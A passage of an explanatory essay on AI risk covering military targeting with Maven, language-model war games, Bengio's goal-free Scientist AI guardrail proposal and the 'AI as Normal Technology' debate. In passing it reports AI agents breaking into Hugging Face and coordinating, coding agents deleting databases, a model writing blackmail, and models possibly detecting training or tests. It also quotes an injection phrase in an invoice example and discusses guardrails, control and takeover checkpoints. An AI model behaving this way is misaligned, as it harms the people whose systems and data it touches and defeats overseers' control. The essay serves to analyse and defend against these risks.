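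The time depends on how many people share the work. A single commander approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each. The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day, which would give the commander just over four minutes. Large staffs do most of the checking, of course, but they are shrinking. *Integrated AI* quotes a Palantir architect, Chad Wahlquist, who said that targeting normally took 2,000 intelligence officers and now takes 20. If each officer spends a 12-hour shift on nothing else, the working time available for each target is:

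| Officers | At 1,000 targets a day | At 342 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 24 hours | 70 hours |
| 20 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |

Wahlquist was promoting his company's product and may not have been describing the war in Iran, so the table shows only what his figures would imply. It also leaves out the "thousands of hours" that the Israeli military has said the two countries spent identifying sites beforehand. But 5,000 hours for 5,000 sites would be one hour each, and three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have received an updated check.

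More review time might not have saved the school. According to Albergotti, reviewers look over targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who spent an hour reading the record that listed the Minab building as a naval facility would have approved the target with more confidence. To find the mistake, the reviewer needed either a recent satellite image to compare with an old one or the analyst's note from 2019. US doctrine includes a separate step, target vetting, to check the accuracy of the intelligence. This step is optional, and The Decoder reports that nobody has established whether it took place.

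A rough formula shows why both the pace and the quality of the check matter:

expected wrongful strikes = *N* × *q* × (1 − *c*)

Here *N* is the number of targets, *q* is the share that are wrong, and *c* is the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch. As an invented example, suppose one target in 200 is wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of those. Then 1,000 targets lead to one wrongful strike, and 13,000 lead to 13. If haste lowers the catch rate to 60 percent, 13,000 targets lead to 26. For a site like Minab, where every reviewer may have relied on the same outdated record, *c* could be close to zero no matter how many people approved the strike.

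The commanders had far more authority to refuse than Michael McDonald had over the humanities grants, and no published account describes anyone overruling an officer who objected to the school as a target. The pressures against refusing were less direct. Erfan reports that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and according to EconoTimes no specialist of this kind assessed the site. Brian Hudson points out in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that no rule requires the military to pause and investigate after grave harm to civilians. An officer who wanted to slow down on the first day would have delayed an operation whose commander was praising its speed. Automation bias would also make officers less likely to object.

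The military could answer much of this by publishing how many of Maven's recommendations reviewers rejected, and why. A very low number could mean that the recommendations were excellent or that the review was a formality. Checking a sample of the approved targets afterward would help show which. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterward, more than in whether a human or a machine decides.

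### Language models as heads of state

Researchers have also given language models much larger decisions in simulated war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model run eight fictional countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could choose from 27 actions, from sending messages to launching a nuclear attack, and another language model described the consequences. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began peacefully.

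The team tested five models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. All of them escalated in ways that were hard to predict, often by building up arms. In rare cases, a country used nuclear weapons. The base version of GPT-4 was the most violent. It once justified a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it!" and in another game reproduced the opening text of *Star Wars*.

A second study from 2024, *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with people, which the first did not. Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and had OpenAI's models simulate teams in the same crisis. The people and the models agreed about many of the options, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on which model the researchers used and how they set up the discussion. Describing the simulated players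 as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results, so someone who used such a simulation to predict a particular adversary's actions could be badly misled.

The models in both studies are now far out of date. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, published *AI Arms and Influence*, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

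At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model made a concession or withdrew, even when it was losing, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Models responded to threats more often by escalating than by complying. GPT-5.2 looked restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when the game had a deadline, so testing it only without a deadline would have been misleading.

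The newer models were more capable than those of 2024, bluffing and reasoning about what the other side believed, but this did not make them more peaceful. The 95 percent figure is harder to interpret because Payne had no human teams play the same games, and his scenarios started in a crisis and included nuclear weapons as an option. People might also use nuclear weapons more freely in a game than in real life.

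### What the games measure

The role-play account of the blackmail experiment also applies here. A model in a war game continues a text about a crisis, and its training data includes many thrillers and books on strategy in which crises get worse. Rivera and colleagues suggest this too, noting that scholars of international relations have written more about how countries escalate than about how they step back. The base model's *Star Wars* passage also fits this account, since it draws on fiction about a war.

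This is a good reason not to read the games as forecasts of what a language model would do with real missiles, but it is less reassuring about using models for advice. A military staff that consulted a model in a crisis would give it intelligence reports, threats, options and a deadline, much like the text in Payne's games. Central Command had reportedly already used Claude to simulate battle scenarios. If restraint tends to fail in simulations, planners who read enough of them may come to believe that it fails in reality, even if they still make every decision themselves.

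The better objection is that no state is known to have given a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons. The games have the model make the leader's decisions, which governments say they will not allow.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither joint statement. Congress also stated in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

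Apart from the act, these are political commitments that a later government can drop, and none comes with inspections. They also allow AI in the systems that detect missiles, sort intelligence and plan responses. The word "informing" in the American commitment matters here because it covers the people who interpret a warning as well as the president who acts on it. But the commitment leaves open how much software may do before a person interprets the warning.

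A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, which might leave a president ten minutes to decide how to respond. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had very little time to judge the warning. He reported it as a malfunction because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and because ground radar showed nothing. If a language model had combined the satellite warning and the radar data into one confidently worded paragraph, he might not have had separate sources to compare.

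That is speculation, as is most of the argument about language models and nuclear war, necessarily. The reports about Minab are firmer, and they support caution about handing over control. Officers apparently relied on a system to catch an error that its maker says it was not meant to catch, while working at a pace that left people little time to look. But Maven is mostly not a language model, and nobody has shown that anything Claude wrote helped put the school on the list. Minab, the deadliest case so far, is therefore much better evidence about the people and procedures around the software than about text generators.

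## The proposal to build predictors that never act

Human approval does not protect anyone when the people approving have no time to check. One way around this is to build AI that never acts, so that they have nothing to approve. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI, which would estimate how probable statements are and would have no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of neural networks, has since founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it.

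He and his co-authors argue that an AI system needs intelligence, ways of affecting the world and goals before it can escape human control. Taking away any one of these should remove most of the danger. Their design keeps the intelligence, removes the goals, and limits the system's effect on the world to the probabilities it gives.

Bengio and his co-authors disagree with sceptics who say that the language models we already have only predict. They argue that a language model imitates people, who have goals, tell lies and try to protect themselves, and that developers then reward it for results. They think engineers would need a different kind of training to get a system that only predicts.

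### A model of the world and a way to question it

Scientist AI has two parts. The world model generates theories about what causes what, and weighs them by how well they explain the data. The inference machine, a neural network, uses those theories to answer questions. The proposal's analogy is the game of Go. The world model is like the rules, which fit on a page of code, and the inference machine is like the large network needed to work out what follows from them and play well.

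The weight of each theory follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory)

The first factor favours short theories. A theory that takes 10 more bits to write down than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight, so it has to make the data about a thousand times more probable to match it. To answer a question, the inference machine takes a weighted average of all the theories' predictions. It cannot consider every theory, so the network learns to approximate the average.

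The training data also needs preparation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Flat Earth Society web page that says the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. An ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like this. Scientist AI would instead learn that the society made the claim, which is true, and would estimate separately whether the claim itself is true. A user could then ask what is true as well as what someone would say.

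The same step might help against fraud. If an invoice contains the sentence "ignore your previous instructions", the system would receive it as something the sender wrote, with no more authority than any other claim. In the proposal, this protection is expected to be only partial, and the details are left to later work.

### Checking another system's actions

The predictor's first practical use would be as a guardrail, a program that estimates how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks it if the estimate is above a threshold. Suppose a company's bill-paying agent reads that a supplier has changed banks and generates a command to update the account number. With made-up values, the guardrail might find two explanations:

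| Explanation | Weight | Chance that the company loses money |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier really has changed banks | 80% | 1% |
| Someone has forged the invoice | 20% | 95% |

The average is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.198, or about 20 percent, so a guardrail with a 2 percent threshold would block the command. A system that used only the more likely explanation would estimate the risk at 1 percent and allow the command. Bengio and colleagues consider this kind of overconfidence a common fault of ordinary training. They would similarly have the guardrail block an action if it would be harmful under any reasonably plausible reading of a vague rule.

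However, a threshold for single actions does not limit the total risk. If an agent takes thousands of actions that each stay below the threshold, the guardrail would block none of them, even though their small risks could add up to an unacceptable one. The 2026 paper acknowledges this problem and suggests giving the whole system a risk budget to divide among its outputs, but does not work out how.

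Somebody also has to define harm. According to the 2026 paper, a definition that could withstand a system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human wishes. The paper argues that an imperfect definition is enough for the guardrail because the predictor isn't searching for loopholes. But the agent the guardrail checks may be searching for them, as OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face, so the 2025 paper requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent.

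### What LawZero has published

LawZero opened in June 2025 with $30 million and more than 15 researchers, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025). Its main publication since then is the July 2026 paper, which argues mathematically that the predictor would be safe.

The argument concerns what training might produce by accident. The authors call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind its own guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. They prove that

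P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

To define *R*, they group untrained networks by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

The proof takes only a few lines, and its conclusion depends on whether the two numbers are small. For *C*, the authors point out that training would never reward the predictor for what happens after it answers, a property they call "consequence-invariance". Training would therefore not directly favour the dangerous networks.

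Their case for a small *R* is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users before the harm occurred. If 1 percent of networks made any one of those mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

The paper calls this an illustration and says the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the number is not very informative. A single misconception in a neural network, such as the belief that flattery is harmless, could produce all 10,000 mistakes at once. Coding agents' errors cluster in the same way. The paper also says that *R* and *C* can't be computed directly in practice, and that experiments could show that *R* is too large but could not by themselves show that it is small enough.

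The paper carefully lists what would have to be true for its case to hold, and much of it is untested. It specifies what the program that prepares the training data must achieve, but does not supply the program. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), also states that the case does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

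LawZero has also published experiments on existing language models. Its researchers disturbed the activity inside models from three families while the models processed one particular sentence, then asked them which sentence had been affected. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances, switching off part of the network, is also a common training technique, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. This is a reason to want a system with no stake in how its training turns out, but the experiments don't show that anyone can build one.

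At the end of July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components. According to Be Giant's enthusiastic November article, *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### Oracles and the bank run

Researchers have long discussed AI that only answers questions, which they call an oracle. The 2012 article *Thinking Inside the Box*, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, discusses how to control and use one. According to Bengio and colleagues, earlier work on oracles looked for ways to contain a superintelligence once it existed, whereas they hope to train a system that never develops preferences.

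Even a well-contained oracle affects the world, because people act on its answers. A forecast can change the very thing it is about. Suppose a respected system publishes a forecast *p* of the chance that a bank will suffer a run. Some depositors read it and withdraw their money, so that the true probability becomes

P(run) = 0.05 + 0.9*p*

An accurate forecast has to equal the probability of a run once the forecast is published. Solving *p* = 0.05 + 0.9*p* gives *p* = 0.5, so the only accurate forecast is 50 percent. Publishing it makes a run ten times as likely as publishing a forecast of zero would.

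A system could arrive at 50 percent without planning anything. Suppose its first forecast is 5 percent, which would be right if nobody saw it. Publication raises the risk to 9.5 percent, so its developers correct the forecast to 9.5 percent, which raises the risk to 13.6 percent. Each correction makes the forecast more accurate but also increases the risk to the bank, and after 20 corrections the forecast is 44.5 percent.

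The result also depends on how the developers measure accuracy. They can't observe the true probability of a single event, so they might use a common penalty, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. These are the average penalties once the forecast has had its effect:

| Published forecast | True risk of a run | Error in the forecast | Average penalty |
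|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5 points | 0.05 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 points | 0.088 |
| 50% | 50% | None | 0.25 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 4.5 points | 0.088 |
| 100% | 95% | 5 points | 0.05 |

The accurate forecast gets the worst penalty because a bank run that is as likely as not is hard to predict. A system trained to minimise the penalty on its published forecasts would learn to forecast either 0 or 100 percent. Both forecasts make the outcome easy to predict, and the penalty does not favour the one that saves the bank. Bengio and colleagues warn more generally that a system rewarded for long-term accuracy may do well by making the world more predictable.

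The example supports caution even if one accepts everything Emily Bender says about language models. The system takes no action and doesn't need to understand what a bank is. Depositors give it control by believing it, and the 0.9 in the formula measures how much. If they mostly ignored the forecast and the number were 0.1, the only accurate forecast would be 5.6 percent, and publishing it would have little effect. Most forecasts are probably closer to this second case. But a system known for being right would have more influence, so the problem gets worse as the predictor improves.

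### What a careful designer could do about it

LawZero's design would remove the reward that causes the problem. The predictor would learn from a fixed set of records, and its developers could not choose between versions by checking which version's published forecasts came true. If a run occurred, it could be added to the data for a later version as another fact to explain. Training would not push the predictor towards 0, 50 or 100 percent.

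The designers must still decide what to publish. The 2025 paper suggests asking a hypothetical question, such as how likely a run would be if nobody ever saw the answer. This approach works well for private planning but badly for public announcements. The system's answer of 5 percent would be correct, but it would be wrong as a public forecast because publishing it would raise the risk to 9.5 percent.

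The 2026 paper requires a published forecast to be one the predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of publishing it. For the bank, that forecast is a 50 percent chance of a run. The guardrail would then compare publishing with saying nothing. If silence leaves the risk at 5 percent, publishing multiplies the odds of a run by 19, from 1:19 to 1:1, and a strict guardrail that counted bank runs as harm would withhold the forecast. This seems the right decision, but the paper's method assumes that silence is safe. If depositors learned that the system withholds only dangerous forecasts, its silence would frighten them too.

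Some situations have several accurate forecasts because people's reactions to a forecast change the outcome. Suppose depositors would ignore any forecast of a bank's failure below 30 percent and panic at anything higher. The true risk might be 5 percent if they ignored the forecast and 90 percent if they panicked. Forecasts of 5 and 90 percent would then both be accurate, and honesty alone would give a predictor no grounds for choosing between them. In the 2026 proposal, separate software makes the choice using written rules that people can inspect, such as a rule to prefer the forecast with less predicted harm.

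There may also be no accurate forecast. Suppose a bank has an 80 percent risk of failing, but the central bank will step in and cut the risk to 2 percent if the forecast is 50 percent or more. In such cases the paper allows the software to publish the forecast with the smallest error. In whole percentages that would be 49 percent, which is wrong by 31 points and leaves the risk at 80 percent. A forecast of 50 percent would be wrong by 48 points, but the central bank would step in. The guardrail might catch this, but only by considering the forecast's consequences as well as its accuracy.

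### Modelling agents without becoming one

A good predictor of human affairs has to predict people who plan, bargain and lie, and it will increasingly have to predict AI agents too. It therefore needs an accurate model of how they pursue goals, and some researchers worry that this model could start to influence the system's own answers.

A language model asked to continue a fraudster's email may write a fraudulent one, much as the models at Summit Bridge wrote blackmail. Scientist AI would avoid this by giving probabilities about the fraudster instead of writing as him. LawZero hopes the system can predict harmful behavior without engaging in it, as a detective can work out what a thief will do next without stealing anything. But a user could still ask which of ten methods of attacking a power station was most likely to work, and an honest answer would be dangerous even if the system had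 no goals.

A less obvious risk is that the predictor might learn to plan because planning helps with prediction. A network has limited computing power to divide among the parts of a problem. If it could work out which calculations would be most useful, it might predict better than a network that followed fixed rules. Nobody knows whether this kind of planning would lead to goals about anything outside the calculation, but training that evaluates only the answers might not reveal those goals.

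Bengio and colleagues reply that a theory with hidden goals takes more bits to write, and even 10 extra bits divide its starting weight by about a thousand. Making secret plans would also use up computing power that the network needs for its predictions. This argument is persuasive when the hidden goals add nothing to the explanation, but it is weaker if the world really does contain schemers, because a good theory has to describe them anyway and so already includes most of those bits. The only extra bits needed are those that would let one of the modelled schemers influence the answers, and nobody knows how many that would take.

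The 2026 paper adds a way to check the predictor for problems. Before giving a probability, the system can list the statements it relied on, and the predictor assigns each of them a probability that inspectors can check. Training would penalize the system for explanations that did not support their conclusions. The paper acknowledges that a network might encode beliefs it cannot put into words, and that the problem of extracting all of a model's knowledge is only partly solved.

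### Putting the predictor in a loop

The practical objection is that a short program can turn any good predictor into an agent. A user types in a goal. The program lists some possible commands, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve the goal, runs the most likely one, adds the result to the next query and repeats. LawZero's predictor would have no memory of earlier queries, but the program can supply one by including the history each time.

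This arrangement can be unsafe even if the predictor has no goal and its probabilities are honest. If the goal were to pass OpenAI's cybersecurity test, and breaking into Hugging Face offered the best chance of passing, the program would choose the break-in.

The proposers raised this objection themselves in 2025. They propose using a second copy of the predictor to check questions and answers for danger, restricting who can use the system, and relying on laws and treaties for the rest. They write that "none of these risks can be mitigated by technical solutions alone". In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues are more open to agents. Where a system has to act, they want ordinary, readable software to contain the goal and choose the actions, while the predictor inside it remains neutral.

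This would be an improvement on the agents companies sell now, because an inspector could read the goal in the program. Nobody can reliably read the goals, if any, in a network trained by reinforcement learning. But a goal that is easy to read can still be a terrible one, and the safeguards work only on people who use LawZero's software. Anyone with their own copy of the predictor could leave the guardrail out. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, an essay that favours AI tools over autonomous systems, similarly argues that users can probably remove the safety measures built into publicly released models. It proposes strict limits on which systems developers may release.

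The proposal might therefore prevent one of the two dangers in the argument for caution, that developers create a system with aims they never intended. But it does little to stop people from giving a well-behaved system a bad goal and the power to pursue it, which is the other danger.

### Cost, competition and usefulness

A guardrail as capable as the agent it checks would be expensive to train and run. A guardrail about the same size as the agent could roughly double the computing needed for each step if it examined every command, and considering several explanations would add more. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio said that LawZero first has to demonstrate the method so that donors, governments or AI companies will pay to train the system at the scale of leading models.

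Until then, the plan is to adapt existing language models as guardrails. This is much cheaper, but the guardrails start out with the habits of human writers that Bengio wants to avoid. The 2025 paper accepts this as a temporary compromise because dangerous agents may arrive before the full system is ready.

Bengio and colleagues see competition between companies and between countries as a main cause of the danger. They cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, and they think only global coordination can stop a race for something that valuable. A useful system without goals might make an agreement easier, because countries would give up less by signing. This hope is reasonable, but it depends on how much such a system could do.

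A predictor that never acts might still contribute a lot to science. The 2025 paper describes a cycle in which the system generates rival theories, calculates which experiment would best distinguish between them, and leaves people to run it and report the result. Programs that predict the shapes of proteins have already been very useful to biologists without pursuing goals. A predictor might also be able to write mathematical proofs, since a proof is text, but OpenAI's recent results came from agents, and nobody has shown that a system trained in LawZero's way could match them.

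*Engineering the future* makes the broader claim that people could get almost everything they want from AI through passive oracles, specialised programs and other tools. The essay argues that we don't need an AI nuclear physicist because we already have nuclear physicists who could use better tools. It admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this a real drawback. Patients who died waiting would lose much more than companies that had to do without an agent.

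The prospects look worse for office work and programming, where the economic incentive to build agents is strong. LawZero's method also rules out rewarding the predictor for the results it brings about in the world, which is how developers made agents more reliable. The 2026 paper argues, without testing it, that the system could keep everything an ordinary language model learns from predicting text. Even if that is right, the predictor would match a base model, not the agents that companies sell in 2026.

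A guardrail has better commercial prospects because it doesn't have to replace agents. A bank that would never give a coding agent access to its accounts might do so if a trustworthy program could block dangerous commands. That would make agents safer, and people would probably use them for more. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing models, and that it might work with companies such as Cohere to build its method into their products. The article also includes the remark that if other models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's, "we'll still be opening champagne bottles in this place."

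Bengio wrote a post in September, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, about the causes of the year's incidents. Yet LawZero is now researching how to build agents on top of its predictor, and its published safety case does not cover them.

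## The proposal to treat AI as an ordinary technology under human control

Yoshua Bengio hopes to make AI safer by building systems that have no goals, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can stay safe with the systems they already have by deciding how much power to give them. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, is the most developed argument against expecting a catastrophe from AI. Unlike Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's argument, it does not depend on AI being incompetent.

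In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as those did, and to remain a tool that people can control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, roughly what it can do, from its power, which they define as the ability to change its environment. An agent that can find flaws in any bank's software but can only write suggestions to one employee has great capability and little power. The toy word predictor wired to a dam has a good deal of power despite having almost no capability.

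Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep growing more capable indefinitely. They would rather keep capable systems from getting enough power to cause a catastrophe than concentrate on alignment, which means getting a system to want what people want. The usual fear is that AI systems will gain power as they become more capable, and that people will then lose control of them. People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, concentrate on alignment because they doubt that anyone can keep such a system from gaining power.

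In this proposal, as in the argument for caution, handing over control is the decisive step. Its proponents disagree with that argument mainly about how likely a disaster is. They expect people to withhold control where mistakes would be disastrous, and to catch most failures where they hand it over.

The attack on Hugging Face challenges this view, because OpenAI's agents used their capability to take power nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the defence is better security around the model, and that defenders can use AI too. Hugging Face did detect the attack largely with its own AI. However, its defences limited the damage but did not prevent the break-in, so keeping power from a capable system takes more than deciding not to grant it.

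They also doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who use it. They predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. The experiments in which AI beat professional canvassers at raising donations don't refute the second prediction, since the essay had already pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily.

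In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, sees no reason for the limit on forecasting ability to be at the human level. The group points out that an observer in 1980 might have taken professional pundits for the best possible forecasters, but researchers later found ordinary people who did better, and teams of those people did better still.

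### Why adoption is slow where mistakes are costly

A new AI method can appear suddenly, but companies have to build products from it, and organisations have to change how they work before the products make much difference. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little to raise factories' productivity. The gains came when owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

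Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 cases in which decisions about individuals relied on statistical predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still used simple methods that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its clues was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

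They expect the market to punish this sort of failure, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

Cars are a good example, but crashes are unusually easy to notice and to blame on a company. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast cars with social media, where researchers still argue about what harm the recommendation algorithms do and neglecting safety has hurt companies less. A language model that summarises files for officials is probably more like social media, because an official who acts on a bad summary may never learn that it was bad.

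They also argue that an organisation would require a system to perform well on less important work before using it for consequential decisions. For example, it would not give more responsibility to a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch some quickly.

How much such a record proves depends on its length. If a system makes a serious error in a share *p* of its decisions, and the errors are independent, the chance of *n* decisions without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

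*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 10,000 decisions without a serious error, an organisation can be fairly confident only that the rate of serious errors is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a system making 1,000 decisions a day would make a serious error every three or four days. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million decisions without a serious error, and they would have to resemble the decisions the system will face later. The evidence is weaker still if the model behaves better when it detects a test.

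Coding agents have deleted databases whose owners had nothing like such a record when the agents got access to live data. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how careful organisations adopt technology, but a startup can skip every stage of that process in an afternoon.

"AI as Normal Technology" makes more practical recommendations than requiring a person to approve every action. It argues that such a person either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a competitor with a less safe system. It instead recommends audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, minimal access and reversible actions. Replit adopted several of these measures after its agent deleted a customer's data. None of them can undo a missile strike, however, and the essay explicitly excludes military AI because its capabilities are classified and it would need separate analysis.

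### AI as a relative of bureaucracy

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, also reject the idea that AI is a creature with its own plans. With two colleagues, they had already argued in *Science* that large models are a "cultural and social technology" (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, 2025). They develop the social part of that argument in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026).

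They compare language models to markets and bureaucracies. No one can keep track of millions of people, so large societies rely on simplified summaries. A price sums up a great deal about supply and demand, and a census category sums up a household. A language model summarizes an enormous body of text, and people can question the model in ordinary language.

Every summary leaves things out, and the choice of what to leave out can favour one group over another. In nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners learned to mix in just enough good grain to sell poor grain at the higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to organise against something that looked like a technical standard.

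Farrell and Shalizi expect language models to have blind spots of their own. Training for good average performance makes a model worse at rare cases, and the model may give no sign that a case is rare. An official can reconsider what a rule is for when a case is unusual, whereas a program applies the categories it has. The program that marked a contract for hospital ceiling lifts as cancellable made this kind of mistake.

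They also think that belief in an all-purpose AI can do damage before any such AI exists. One of them asked somebody close to the Department of Government Efficiency whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AI able to replace the experts would arrive in 2026. Bender similarly warns that people give machines unwarranted authority.

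Thinking of AI as a bureaucracy gives us little idea of how much harm it could do. Farrell and Shalizi recall that in Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests. The central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. The statistics had no goals of their own, but the government acted on these false summaries, and people who knew the truth could not correct it in time. If language models start to supply such summaries, the danger will depend on who acts on them and whether anyone can object.

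### The argument from checkpoints

Some sceptics argue that even a very capable AI could not destroy humanity unless people first let several things happen. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and suggested that they would then switch the computers off. Schmidt has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, mainly through deliberate misuse.

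Swoboda and colleagues, who also examined the argument from human frailty, call this the checkpoints argument. In their reconstruction, people have at least five chances to intervene:

- They can decide not to build a superintelligent AI.
- They can keep control of the energy, chips and other resources it needs.
- They can stop short of automating the whole economy.
- They can deny it access to weapons of mass destruction.
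- They can shut it down if it becomes a threat.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the last four because each comes after a superintelligence exists. Such a system could manipulate people, make money in financial markets, hack into weapons systems and copy itself to other computers. It might also become so embedded in power grids and banking that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption.

They find the first checkpoint more promising, but it requires people to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and to agree not to build it. Models' abilities have surprised their developers before, and developers understand little of how the models work inside. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but no leading laboratory joined.

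The reply about the later checkpoints will not persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, because it assumes that enough intelligence can overcome almost any obstacle, which they deny. The reply about the first checkpoint is stronger because it relies only on uncertainty and competition, both of which already exist.

The number of checkpoints can also make the argument look safer than it is. Suppose there are five and people have an 80 percent chance of acting at each one. If the chances are independent, people miss all five with a probability of

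0.2^5 = 0.00032

or about 1 in 3,100. But if there is a 10 percent chance of a race so intense that nobody dares to stop at any of them, the overall risk is at least 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but competition is just the sort of pressure that would act on every checkpoint at once.

People may also fail to intervene when they can. One team at OpenAI noticed its agents' messages to one another, as Schmidt would have expected, but the attack on Hugging Face still went ahead two months later.

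### How fast people adopt AI

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the wrong adopters. Hospitals that buy prediction tools are careful, but its members argue that the most aggressive users will set the pace. Anyone can open a chatbot without asking an institution for permission. AI Futures Project cites these figures, all from 2025 or earlier:

| Group | Reported use of AI |
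|---|---|
| Doctors | 76% had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions |
| Legal professionals | Use rose from 19% to 79% in a year |
| Programmers | 62% used AI to help write code |
| Government employees | 51% used AI daily or several times a week |

The group also mentions Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. After an update in July 2025, the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly, and when it came back, millions of people went on asking it for facts. Around the same time, the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

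One of the group's examples is weaker. In April 2025 several news outlets suggested that AI had produced the formula for President Trump's tariffs, because four popular chatbots recommended much the same formula when asked, but the government denied it. The match can't show where officials got the formula, since a person might also think of the same shortcut if it were obvious enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, because an official could get a country's tariff rates from a chatbot in one session.

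Neither set of figures measures how much control people have handed over. A doctor who types in a treatment plan and asks whether it has any obvious problems is using AI for a serious decision but still making that decision. The doctors who hardly benefited from GPT-4 in a trial can't have been deferring to it much. The measures that matter are how often people change their decisions because of a model's answer and how often they would have caught a wrong answer, but usage surveys don't cover either.

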